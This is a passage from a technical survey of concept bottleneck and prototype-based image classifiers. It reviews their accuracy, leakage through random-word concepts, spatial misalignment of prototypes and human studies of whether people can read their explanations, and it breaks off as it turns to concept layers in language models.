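| M-CBM, 2026 | ImageNet | 2,648 | No | 72.2% | 76.2% |

Only the gaps within a row are comparable across papers. The 2022 and 2023 papers both used a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) trained on CUB from the same public collection, but they report accuracies of 61.2% and 76.7% for it. Measured by the gaps, a concept layer lowers accuracy by two or three percentage points on bird images and about four on ImageNet. This loss hardly shrank between 2023 and 2026, but the number of concepts needed for each decision fell.

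A better backbone raises accuracy much more. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compares several backbones on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With a ResNet, the best CBM reached 90.1%, against 91.3% without a concept layer. With Perception Encoder, a much stronger backbone, it reached 96.1%, against 96.6%. The accuracy loss from the concept layer therefore fell from 1.2 points to about half a point. This is encouraging for scaling, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the stronger network detects the concepts more accurately or encodes more extra information in their scores.

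Tapli and colleagues reached 81.6% accuracy on the full ImageNet, below the 84.0% that LaBo reported in 2022. Their 86.7% on CUB is the highest result among these models. It is also ten points above what others report for a plain ResNet-18 trained on CUB, so the backbones probably differ.

### Random words work too

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, replaced GPT-3's bird attributes with "concepts" made of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. The random concepts gave the same accuracy on CUB as the GPT-3 attributes when 512 were used, but far lower accuracy when only 64 were used.

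Tapli and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet100 with strings such as "hboxpfschan" and with terms from Roman law. Linear CBMs built on either list were more than 85% accurate. With the legal terms, the explanation for recognizing an animal would be a concept like "jurisprudentes".

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) reported a related result in *Waffling around for Performance*, without training a concept layer. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with sentences that each name a class, and earlier work had added GPT-written descriptions to these sentences. Replacing the descriptions with random words and characters worked about as well. This is weaker evidence about CBMs, because the class name stays in the sentence. It suggests that the descriptions contributed little meaning of their own, whereas Yan and colleagues showed that a trained layer can classify birds through concepts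 unrelated to birds.

### Why nonsense is enough

Suppose a backbone represents an image with two features, whose values are 3 and 1. The concept layer has two units, named "handle" and "fifth". The first happens to compute the sum of the features, 4, and the second their difference, 2. Whatever the units are named, a label predictor can recover both features from them, since (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 and (4 − 2) / 2 = 1.

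The same holds for larger layers. Let $z$ be the $d$ features and $W$ the matrix that turns them into $k$ concept scores, $Wz$. If $k \ge d$ and the rows of $W$ point in sufficiently varied directions, as random ones almost certainly do, there is a matrix $W^+$ that undoes the step, so that $W^+Wz = z$. Any linear classifier on the features, $w^\top z + b$, can then be rewritten as a linear classifier on the concept scores:

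$$w^\top z + b = (w^\top W^+)(Wz) + b.$$

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, also worked out what happens with fewer concepts. For random $W$, the expected squared error in copying the original classifier is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added and reaches zero at $k = d$.

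The ResNet-50 backbone in the ImageNet rows above has 2,048 features, and the label-free CBM for ImageNet has more than twice as many concepts. If its final layer could use all the concepts freely, it could reproduce any linear classifier on the backbone's features, regardless of what the concepts were named.

In practice, fewer concepts than features can be enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that a network's features tend to vary along far fewer than $d$ dimensions. If the features lie in a flat subspace of $m$ dimensions, $m$ random concepts are enough for exact recovery. On CIFAR-100, CBMs built from the usual concept sources were only slightly more accurate than random layers of the same size.

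Tapli and colleagues attribute the problem to linearity. A linear concept layer followed by a linear label predictor is equivalent to a single matrix, which they argue makes the concepts redundant. This is slightly overstated, since a small concept layer or a sparse label predictor restricts which matrices are possible. They add a non-linear step inside the concept layer, between the features and the scores. With this step, random words lower accuracy by about 25 points on ImageNet100. The step also reduces accuracy with relevant concepts, so they train the label predictor to imitate an ordinary classifier to recover some of that accuracy.

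Even so, their ResNet-50 model reached only 35.4% on Places365, a set of scene photographs, where the backbone alone reached 47.3%. The linear label-free CBM lost only five points on that dataset. The two models learned from different image-text models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but part of the earlier model's accuracy may have come from the shortcut. Tapli and colleagues say the new models still need checking for leakage.

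### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues concluded that accuracies are comparable only if the models use equally few concepts per class. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), counts the non-zero weights in the final layer and divides by the number of classes $C$:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\{W_{F,ij} \neq 0\}.$$

Here $W_{F,ij}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $i$. A model with thousands of concepts can still have an NEC of 5 if each class depends on about five of them.

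A low NEC also ensures that a list of the top five concepts doesn't leave out most of the score. For one bird photograph, LaBo's top five concepts each contributed 0.02 to the score, while all the others together contributed 41.69. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each CUB species, 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's changed. Their own model, VLG-CBM, changed 0.12% of its predictions, as expected, because they had trained it to an NEC of 5.

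VLG-CBM gets its labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. Concepts that never receive a box, such as "loud music", drop out. At an NEC of 5, and with the same kinds of backbone as the label-free CBM, the 2024 accuracies were:

| Concept layer | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.9% | 41.5% |
| Label-free CBM | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 73.2% |
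| None (backbone alone) | 76.7% | 76.1% |

With the limit on weights per class, the label-free CBM's accuracy was 21 points lower on CUB and 12 points lower on ImageNet than with its usual 25 to 35 weights. The limit separates meaningful concepts from random ones fairly well on ImageNet, but not on CUB, where random concepts beat the label-free CBM by 15 points. The CUB backbone had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so almost any mixture of its features probably helps to identify a species. With a CLIP backbone that lacked this training, accuracy on CUB fell to 25.4% for random concepts, while VLG-CBM reached 60.4%.

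VLG-CBM's results have a flaw that NEC cannot detect. To save effort, the pipeline runs the detector for a concept only on images of the classes for which the language model proposed it. A concept proposed for only one species can therefore be labeled positive only in photographs of that species, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning to recognize the species. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, VLG-CBM still came close to the backbone's accuracy while using one or two concepts per prediction.

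When the detector checked every concept on every image, accuracy on CUB fell to 69.1%, and real concepts scored only slightly higher than random words. This version was not run on ImageNet, where the labelling was estimated to take about 300 GPU-days.

De Santis and colleagues measured sparsity by the number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead of NEC, which limits the total vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, for example, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts. NCC is the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the absolute contributions to a class score. At an NCC of 5, M-CBM was more accurate than both random words and the corrected VLG-CBM. At an NCC of 10 or more, its accuracy was about the same as with random words. They conclude that sparsity reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, since random words still do much better than chance.

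### Whether the scores are right

These figures don't measure whether a photograph that scores high on "hooked beak" shows a hooked beak. To check that, researchers need images whose concepts are known, and many of the tests use artificial images. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) tested models on Shapes3d, a set of simple rendered scenes, and measured their concept predictions by F1 score, where 1 is perfect. A CBM with full human labels scored 0.99, while LaBo scored 0.56, the label-free CBM 0.57 and VLG-CBM 0.54. The label-free CBM still scored 0.96 on the task itself, so researchers could not have detected its poor concept predictions from its task score.

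Schmalwasser and colleagues separated the two halves of the model in a similar test. Each image shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, and there are 36 classes. They measured class accuracy with each model's learned label predictor, and again with the correct rule for deriving classes from concepts.

| Source of concept labels | Concepts right | Classes right, learned predictor | Classes right, correct rule |
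|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictors were almost perfect in every case because they had adapted to whatever the units encoded. With the correct rule instead, the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels did barely better than chance. Its 85% concept accuracy is misleading, probably because most concepts are absent from most pictures, so a detector can score well while rarely detecting any.

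The first row shows that wrong labels need not be fatal. Write $\tilde c(x)$ for the machine's label, $c^*(x)$ for the true one and $f(x)$ for the backbone's features. At the point where training on machine labels settles, the remaining error signal from the true labels is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes f(x)\big],$$

the average product of the labelling error with each feature. Random mistakes average out to zero. If an annotator marks "boat" whenever it sees water, however, its mistakes always come with the same features, and the unit learns to detect water. More data will not fix that.

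Plain geometric shapes on a white background are unfamiliar to detectors trained on photographs, so these results may exaggerate the problem. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, Srivastava and colleagues found that Grounding DINO detected 97% of the attributes that were present, but 28% of the attributes it reported were wrong. They consider the effect of these false positives minimal, citing example images and the accuracy of their concept bottleneck model. The accuracy is weak support, because models that use random words as concepts can also be accurate.

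There is also evidence that the scores depend too little on the relevant part of the picture. Saralajew and colleagues cite a finding that label-free CBMs' concept scores keep 87% to 90% of their value when the image region showing the concept is deleted. In their own audit, classifiers given CUB's human labels for each individual photograph identified the species at most 37.5% of the time. Noise in the labels is partly to blame, and a machine-made list could contain more useful concepts, so this figure is not an upper limit for the models above. But it makes accuracies above 70% on CUB weaker evidence of good concepts. When Saralajew and colleagues limited a backbone to small patches of the image, the accuracy of species predictions from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%.

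### Narrowing the gap

Researchers who favour machine-generated concepts can reply that the worst results come from careless design. Random words used as concepts can give high accuracy when the final layer is dense, but accuracy falls when it is sparse, at least on ImageNet. Object detectors can remove concepts that aren't visible in the images, and they also make models rely less on the absence of a feature. Absences such as "not long, blue-gray wings" made up 23% of the top reasons for CUB predictions in the label-free CBM, but 0.6% in VLG-CBM, which uses a detector.

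Tying concepts to image regions has limited benefit. In the patch experiment, concept scores for the body, wings and tail often responded most to the bird's head. CUB's labels allow this because they are the same for every image of a species. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) found that VLG-CBM was the only machine-labelled model to avoid leakage on one dataset, but it predicted the labels poorly there. On CelebA's faces, they measured 92% leakage for it.

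Better ways of computing the scores have reduced the loss of accuracy. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) rebuilds each image's features from a small number of concepts and uses the amount of each concept as its score, which gave significantly higher accuracy than using CLIP's similarities. Accuracy, averaged over CUB and two sets of small photographs, nearly stopped rising at 300 concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports matching the original network's accuracy on most of six datasets and coming within two points of it on the others. On three of them, 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of the model's full accuracy. Most of those datasets have 20 classes or fewer, though, so they are a much easier test than ImageNet, which has 1,000.

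Adding a small amount of human labelling is the most promising way to make the concepts more correct. In *Concepts Worth Having*, an ordinary CBM trained with only 0.71% of the human labels scored 0.77 on the Shapes3d concepts, well above all three machine-labelled models. The paper's proposed method combines a limited number of human labels with an image-text model. On CUB, it predicted species 21 points better than the machine-labelled models and beat a CBM trained on all the human labels.

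## Prototypes in image models, and what people make of them

Prototype models illustrate each unit with a picture instead of naming it, so they avoid one weakness of machine-generated concepts, which is that the names can be wrong. But a pair of matched patches explains a prediction only if their similarity score measures a likeness that people can see and depends on what is inside the two patches. Researchers have tested both conditions and found that neither holds reliably.

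### Inside ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet's backbone turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell. By position, a cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues compute the squared distance $d^2$ between a prototype and each of the 49 cells, and convert it into a similarity score:

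$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the score is about 0.7 at a squared distance of 1, 2.4 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01. The woodpecker's head and wing, which scored 6.499 and 4.392, must have been at squared distances of roughly 0.0015 and 0.0125 from their prototypes.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. That score measures how strongly a part is present somewhere in the picture, but not how many times it appears, which is why Elhadri and colleagues list counting among the things prototype models cannot do.

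A linear layer then turns the 2,000 scores into one total per species. At first, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. Training has three stages:

1. The backbone and the prototypes learn together, while the linear layer stays fixed.
2. Each prototype moves to the nearest patch vector from the training photographs of its own species. This step is called projection.
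3. The linear layer learns, with a penalty that pushes its weights between prototypes and other species towards zero. This reduces explanations of the form "it is species A because it does not look like species B".

The first stage minimizes the usual classification loss plus two terms, which Chen and colleagues call the cluster and separation costs:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2.$$

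Here $z$ runs over the patch vectors of training image $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for that image's species. The cluster cost is low when every image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation cost is low when every image's patches are all far from the prototypes of other species.

Both terms depend only on distances between vectors, and training can change the vectors. The loss doesn't require patches with similar vectors to look similar. If photographs of one species differ from those of another in a way people can't see, the network can reduce its loss by making the distances reflect that difference.

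### What projection guarantees

Before projection, a prototype is a vector that may not correspond to any real picture. An earlier prototype network, also from Rudin's group, used a decoder to turn such vectors into pictures, but the decoder failed to produce realistic images from natural photographs. Projection replaces each prototype with the vector of one patch in a training photograph, so ProtoPNet can show that patch.

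Moving the prototypes could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on this change under several assumptions, including that the prototypes move only a little and that each prototype counts only towards its own species. With $m'$ prototypes per species, projection lowers the correct species' total by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and raises any other total by at most the same amount. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. A correct prediction is therefore safe if its total leads the runner-up by at least $2\Delta_{\max}$. For ten prototypes per species, the required lead is between 13.9 and 16.2, depending on $\delta$. That is more than the woodpecker's head and wing scores added together, so the theorem covers only predictions with a wide margin. Predictions with a smaller margin may well survive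 too, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

The theorem concerns accuracy, not what the prototype's vector encodes about its patch or which pixels produced it. ProtoPNet chooses the patch that the user sees by enlarging the 7 × 7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and drawing the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values. This rectangle marks where the score is high, but the information behind the score may come from elsewhere in the photograph.

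### Accuracy, then and now

A single ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on birds. Chen and colleagues added the totals of three ProtoPNets with different backbones and reached 84.8% on cropped photographs, close to the best opaque networks of the time. The combined total can be read in the same way, but each species now has 30 prototypes instead of ten.

Many later designs changed the prototypes or the way the network combines them. ProtoPool shares prototypes among classes, ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree, and TesNet trains each class's prototypes to be as distinct as possible. More recent models add prototypes to large pretrained backbones, such as DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. *Tell me why* (2025) keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains only the prototype part. On photographs of car models, the resulting model is more accurate than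 a linear classifier on DINOv2's features.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result on a large dataset. Its model is 83.2% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for a linear classifier on the same frozen DINOv2 backbone. On four datasets of birds, cars, dogs and flowers, the model's accuracy is within 2.2 points of the backbone's. The named concept layers built for ImageNet lower accuracy by about four points, though on a weaker backbone.

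DisParQ learns 1,024 prototypes without class labels. It uses at most 16 for any image and assigns each location in the image to exactly one of them. A "wheel" prototype alone can't distinguish one wheel from another, so each time DisParQ uses a prototype, it adds a code for how that instance differs from the prototype. A small transformer then reconstructs the backbone's summary of the whole image from the prototypes, codes and locations. This reconstruction is the only input to a linear classifier, so DisParQ has no side channel.

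ProtoPNet scores each class with a weighted sum of similarity scores, which a person could check by hand, but in DisParQ a transformer combines the prototypes before they reach the classifier. As the classifiers built on random words showed, high accuracy doesn't mean that people can interpret the codes.

### When similar vectors don't look similar

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They tested both directions of this condition on CUB.

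Researchers added faint noise to photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, looking for patches that the network would match to a prototype but a person would not. The noise changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice. In one example, it made a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's stomach even more strongly than it had matched the head. The noise changed the explanation, but the predicted species stayed correct.

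They then tried this on 200 photographs, counting an attack as successful if it moved at least one of the five strongest prototypes. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with one backbone and 93% with another. Training the network on noisy images reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell by about 20 percentage points.

Opaque networks are also vulnerable to such noise, and it would not arise by accident. The other experiment is closer to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEGs, at 20% quality. This could happen by accident if someone collected photographs from two sources. People can barely see the difference, so the explanations should hardly change between compressed and uncompressed versions of the same bird photograph.

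Instead, similarity scores dropped sharply when the compression was removed, and different prototypes became the strongest. Accuracy fell too:

| Backbone | Test photographs compressed as in training | Original test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The two test sets differ only in the 100 species whose photographs were compressed. These make up about half the photographs, so accuracy on them must have dropped by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression as a clue to the species. With that clue present, they were more accurate than ordinary ProtoPNets with the same backbones, which scored between 76% and 80%.

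The explanations would not have revealed this, because the user would see a head next to a similar head and conclude that its shape or colour mattered. Compressing a random half of the photographs of every species during training mostly fixed the problem. Accuracy was then 75% to 78% on both test sets, and the scores varied much less, though Hoffmann and colleagues note that some of the effect remained. But this fix requires knowing in advance which invisible property to remove.

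### When the evidence comes from outside the patch

In a deep convolutional network, each cell of the grid draws on an area of the image, called its receptive field, that is much larger than the cell's own square. A high score in the cell over a bird's head can therefore depend partly on the wings, or on the branch behind the bird.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this dependence. For each CUB test photograph, they took the most strongly activated prototype and drew the box that a user would see. They then searched for changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on the contents of the box, no such change could have any effect. They report four measures:

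- **Location change:** how far the box moves, calculated as 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes divided by their combined area.
- **Activation change:** the fraction of the prototype's score that is lost.
- **Rank change:** how many more prototypes from other species now score higher than this one.
- **Accuracy change:** how many points of accuracy the model loses.

Their correction has two parts. An alignment loss penalizes the difference between the prototype's map of scores on the full photograph and its map when everything outside the highlighted region is blacked out. *Masking augmentation* covers random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. The table gives each measure before and after the best version of this correction for each model.

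| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy on altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% → 8.5% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 13.5 → 1.6 | 68.2% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% → 9.0% | 3.4% → 0.1% | 2.9 → 0.4 | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% → 30.0% | 11.2% → 8.4% | 4.5 → 4.1 | 76.0% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% → 20.7% | 6.5% → 1.7% | 12.7 → 6.2 | 70.4% → 78.0% |

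Changes that should be irrelevant according to the explanation reduced the uncorrected ProtoPNet's strongest score by almost a quarter. This is a worst case, because the search is designed to find the most damaging change.

The correction lowered accuracy on normal photographs little, if at all. Masking augmentation alone produced much of the improvement, reducing ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raising its accuracy on normal photographs from 76.4% to 78.6%. The alignment loss lengthened training by about 40%. ProtoPool hardly improved, so the correction doesn't suit every design.

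The choice of backbone and similarity formula also mattered. With VGG-16, which has narrower receptive fields, ProtoPNet's activation change was only 7.0% before any correction. TesNet was robust from the start, and remained so when Sacha and colleagues removed its special loss terms. They suspect this is because its similarity function projects patch vectors onto the prototype instead of measuring distance.

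### Larger backbones mix more of the image

One might expect vision transformers to make this problem worse. They divide an image into patches, and in every layer a mechanism called self-attention mixes information from all the other patches into each patch's vector. After a few layers, the vector for the bird's head can contain information about the whole bird.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested how much prototype and part-based transformers depend on this mixing. They fed each highlighted region through the network alone, with all other patches removed. If the evidence for a species came from the regions shown to the user, accuracy should survive. On CUB, it fell by these amounts:

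| Model | Accuracy lost when each region is processed alone |
|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 33 points |
| ProtoPNet (transformer version) | 40 points |
| ProtoPFormer | 48 points |
| ProtoViT | 82 points |

Some of this loss could occur because the networks had not been trained on isolated regions. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layers and the classifier on such regions, which recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

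They also ran a test on the pixels themselves. Let $e_n(x)$ be the evidence that a model credits to region $n$ of image $x$, and let $x_{-n}$ be the image with that region replaced, for example by its average colour. The share of evidence that remains is

$$\frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_{-n})|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|}.$$

Existing models kept 75% to 95% of a part's evidence after the part was removed. Removing everything except the part changed 8% to 52% of the evidence in a typical model. Together, these results suggest that much of the evidence is redundant, meaning the network can get it from either the part or the rest of the bird. When an explanation credits the head, the head may be sufficient for the prediction, but a user who expects the prediction to change when the head is covered will often be wrong.

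To stop a part's vector from absorbing information from other parts, Tomczyk and colleagues propose IsoPartFormer, which processes each of six parts separately. Some evidence depends on two parts together, so the model also processes each of the 15 possible pairs and counts the result as the pair's evidence. A species' total is the exact sum of these terms. After a part was masked, the model kept only 3% of that part's evidence. Its explanations also predicted the effect of removing a part better than those of earlier models, with a rank correlation of 0.94 against at most 0.34.

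IsoPartFormer had higher average accuracy across 11 datasets than the models that mix information between parts, though its main version uses a very large backbone, which probably accounts for some of that advantage. Each part's contribution also still depends slightly on the others, because the method finds part boundaries using features of the whole image and weights each part by its share of the object's area. Even so, IsoPartFormer is evidence that predictions can still be traced to parts of the image when the backbone is large.

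### Can people tell when the model is wrong?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is the largest of the early human studies. It recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 50 people to each of 19 versions of the study. It compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with GradCAM and BagNet, which produce heatmaps that colour the important regions of a picture. GradCAM computes its heatmap after an ordinary network has made its prediction. BagNet is interpretable by design and adds up evidence from small regions.

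In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right species. Kim and colleagues used birds and hid the species names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations. The results below are for CUB, and the last column covers photographs that the model had classified correctly.

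| Method | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Right species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever method explained them. ProtoPNet's explanations were slightly better than the others at raising doubts about wrong predictions. But when participants had to choose among four species, GradCAM helped them most, although its explanations play no part in making the prediction. This counts against the view that built-in explanations are more useful, though an explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. When the model GradCAM was explaining was wrong, participants picked the right species 26.4% of the time, about as often as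 they would have by guessing.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each matched pair of patches looked. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's own scores. For ProtoPNet, the correlation was negative but not statistically significant. This agrees with what Hoffmann and colleagues had found by altering images, though Kim and colleagues added no artificial noise.

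Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 points more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. ProtoPNet usually loses less accuracy than this, so people might accept the loss even though the explanations don't reliably help them notice mistakes.

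The study simplified the models considerably. Participants shown ProtoPNet saw matched patches but not the scores or weights, and those shown ProtoTree saw only the last two decisions in full because the whole tree had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly, so confusion about decision trees doesn't seem to explain ProtoTree's weak results.

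### Clear prototypes, poor matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticized HIVE for hiding the scores, relying on fine-grained ratings and showing ProtoPNet's rectangles. Because a rectangle can include part of a bird when the model responded to the background, they outlined the activated region instead. They also split interpretability into three simpler questions.

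Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, had to pass a qualification test before judging six prototype models trained on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves from ImageNet. In the first task, they said whether a prototype marked a relevant, identifying part of the subject. In the second, they said whether a prototype and its match in a new photograph showed the same thing. In the third, they saw the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph and guessed which class the model had chosen.

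| Model | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Model's choice guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The middle column matters most because the explanation depends entirely on the claim that "this looks like that." Even for the best model, people saw the likeness less than half the time. Nearly all of ProtoTree's prototypes were acceptable as pictures, but people saw no likeness in about two-thirds of its matches.

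Davoodi and colleagues explain that a classifier can work with such poor matches because a photograph only has to be closer to the prototype of the right class than to those of the other classes, even if it is far from all of them. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven ImageNet classes with only one prototype per class, and those prototypes bore very little resemblance to their matches. Using fewer prototypes makes the explanation shorter, but each one then has to cover a wider variety of images.

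The high scores in the last column should be read with caution. Participants saw a class number and a relative confidence next to each prototype, so they could guess the model's choice by adding up the numbers without looking at the pictures. The test also included only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes led to the same prediction as the full set. For ProtoPool, only 12% of CUB photographs met this condition, and even 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39% of its decisions. The scores show that people can follow the arithmetic of most of these models, which is an advantage over an opaque network, but not that they understand why a patch matched.

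### Duplicates, backgrounds and repairs

ProtoPNet has other faults unrelated to how similarity works. Elhadri and colleagues note that a fixed number of prototypes per class leads to many duplicates, since several species may share the same kind of beak. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) reports that the original ProtoPNet's prototypes also failed to cover different parts of the bird when the model used a DINOv2 backbone.

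Some prototypes represent the background. Chen and colleagues found that the patches nearest to these prototypes often come from several species, so their method can detect and delete them automatically. Other prototypes represent accidental clues that belong to one class. On skin photographs, a model called PIP-Net learned a prototype for coloured patches that appeared only next to benign lesions. A doctor who saw that prototype would know at once that something was wrong. Prototypes can reveal such a problem only when the clue is visible, and the compression in the JPEG experiment was not.

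Prototypes also differ between training runs, even on the same data. Two hospitals that trained the same model could therefore get different explanations for the same picture.

The repairs that Elhadri and colleagues collect mostly address one fault at a time:

- **Duplicates:** ProtoPShare and ProtoPool share prototypes among classes, and PIP-Net penalizes the use of many prototypes.
- **Ambiguous pictures:** ProtoConcepts shows several patches for each prototype instead of one, and LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture.
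- **Misplaced highlights:** ProtoPFaith calculates how much each pixel contributed to a match, instead of enlarging the map of scores.
- **Accidental clues:** ProtoPDebug lets users mark bad prototypes and adds a loss term that stops the model from learning them again.

Because ProtoPDebug depends on human judgement, its accuracy may fall if people reject a useful feature that looks odd to them, and a malicious user could corrupt the model. According to the survey, none of its 53 papers addresses such problems of safety and practical use.

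Accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a repair has worked. In *OPAL* (2026), removing two mechanisms from a prototype model hardly changed its accuracy on CUB, but its prototypes became much less consistent across images and less stable. Researchers therefore use automatic scores for these properties, but such scores may not predict well what people find useful. In HIVE, three automatic measures of whether GradCAM's heatmaps marked the right place had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the predictions.

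Relatively few of these repairs have been tested with people. The study by Davoodi and colleagues is the broadest test, since five of its six models were meant to improve on ProtoPNet. Only TesNet did better than ProtoPNet on both the clarity of its prototypes and the similarity of its matches, and its lead in similarity was small. When participants compared a TesNet match with a ProtoPNet match, they chose each about half the time. ProtoPool shares prototypes, which reduced duplicates but made its decisions much harder to follow. Sacha and colleagues evaluated their correction with automatic measures, so it is still unknown whether better-aligned boxes help people.

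*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) tested its repair, YoursProtoP, on 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets. Participants looked at a prototype that seemed to represent several different things, chose which concepts to separate, and then judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent than the old one. Letting people split ambiguous prototypes is a natural way to repair them, but participants were judging splits they had just made themselves, and the questions didn't cover whether the new prototypes helped them understand or correct a prediction.

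Other studies go beyond ProtoPNet-style models. *ProDG* (2026) generates prototype pictures for an already trained network and asked people to tell explanations based on the network's most strongly activated classes from explanations based on random classes. On ImageNet, people succeeded significantly more often than chance. The pictures play no part in the network's original prediction, so the study tests an after-the-fact explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the HIVE framework to look for the ideal complexity of explanations based on named concepts.

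For large pretrained backbones, Pardyl and colleagues report a user study confirming that DisParQ's concepts are more consistent across images than language-based concepts. HIVE and the study by Davoodi and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so their findings about errors and poor matches may not apply to models with large pretrained backbones. Consistency is also a more modest result than the one HIVE looked for, because a person could recognize the same kind of wheel in every picture and still not notice that the model had identified the wrong car.

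## Concept layers added to trained language models

Researchers have added concept layers to language models that classify text and to models that generate it. Adding them to models that generate text has proved much harder, because the model has to choose each token based on the text before it.

### Why text generation needs a side channel

Suppose a strict CBM writes news articles using four concepts: world, sport, business and technology. Throughout a football report, "sport" is 1 and the other three are 0. The output layer computes its token probabilities from these four values alone, so it gives the same probabilities at every position. It can learn that "team" is more likely than "shares" here, but not which word should follow "the". The topic provides at most 2 bits of information about the whole article, while picking a single token out of 50,000 can take up to 15.6 bits.

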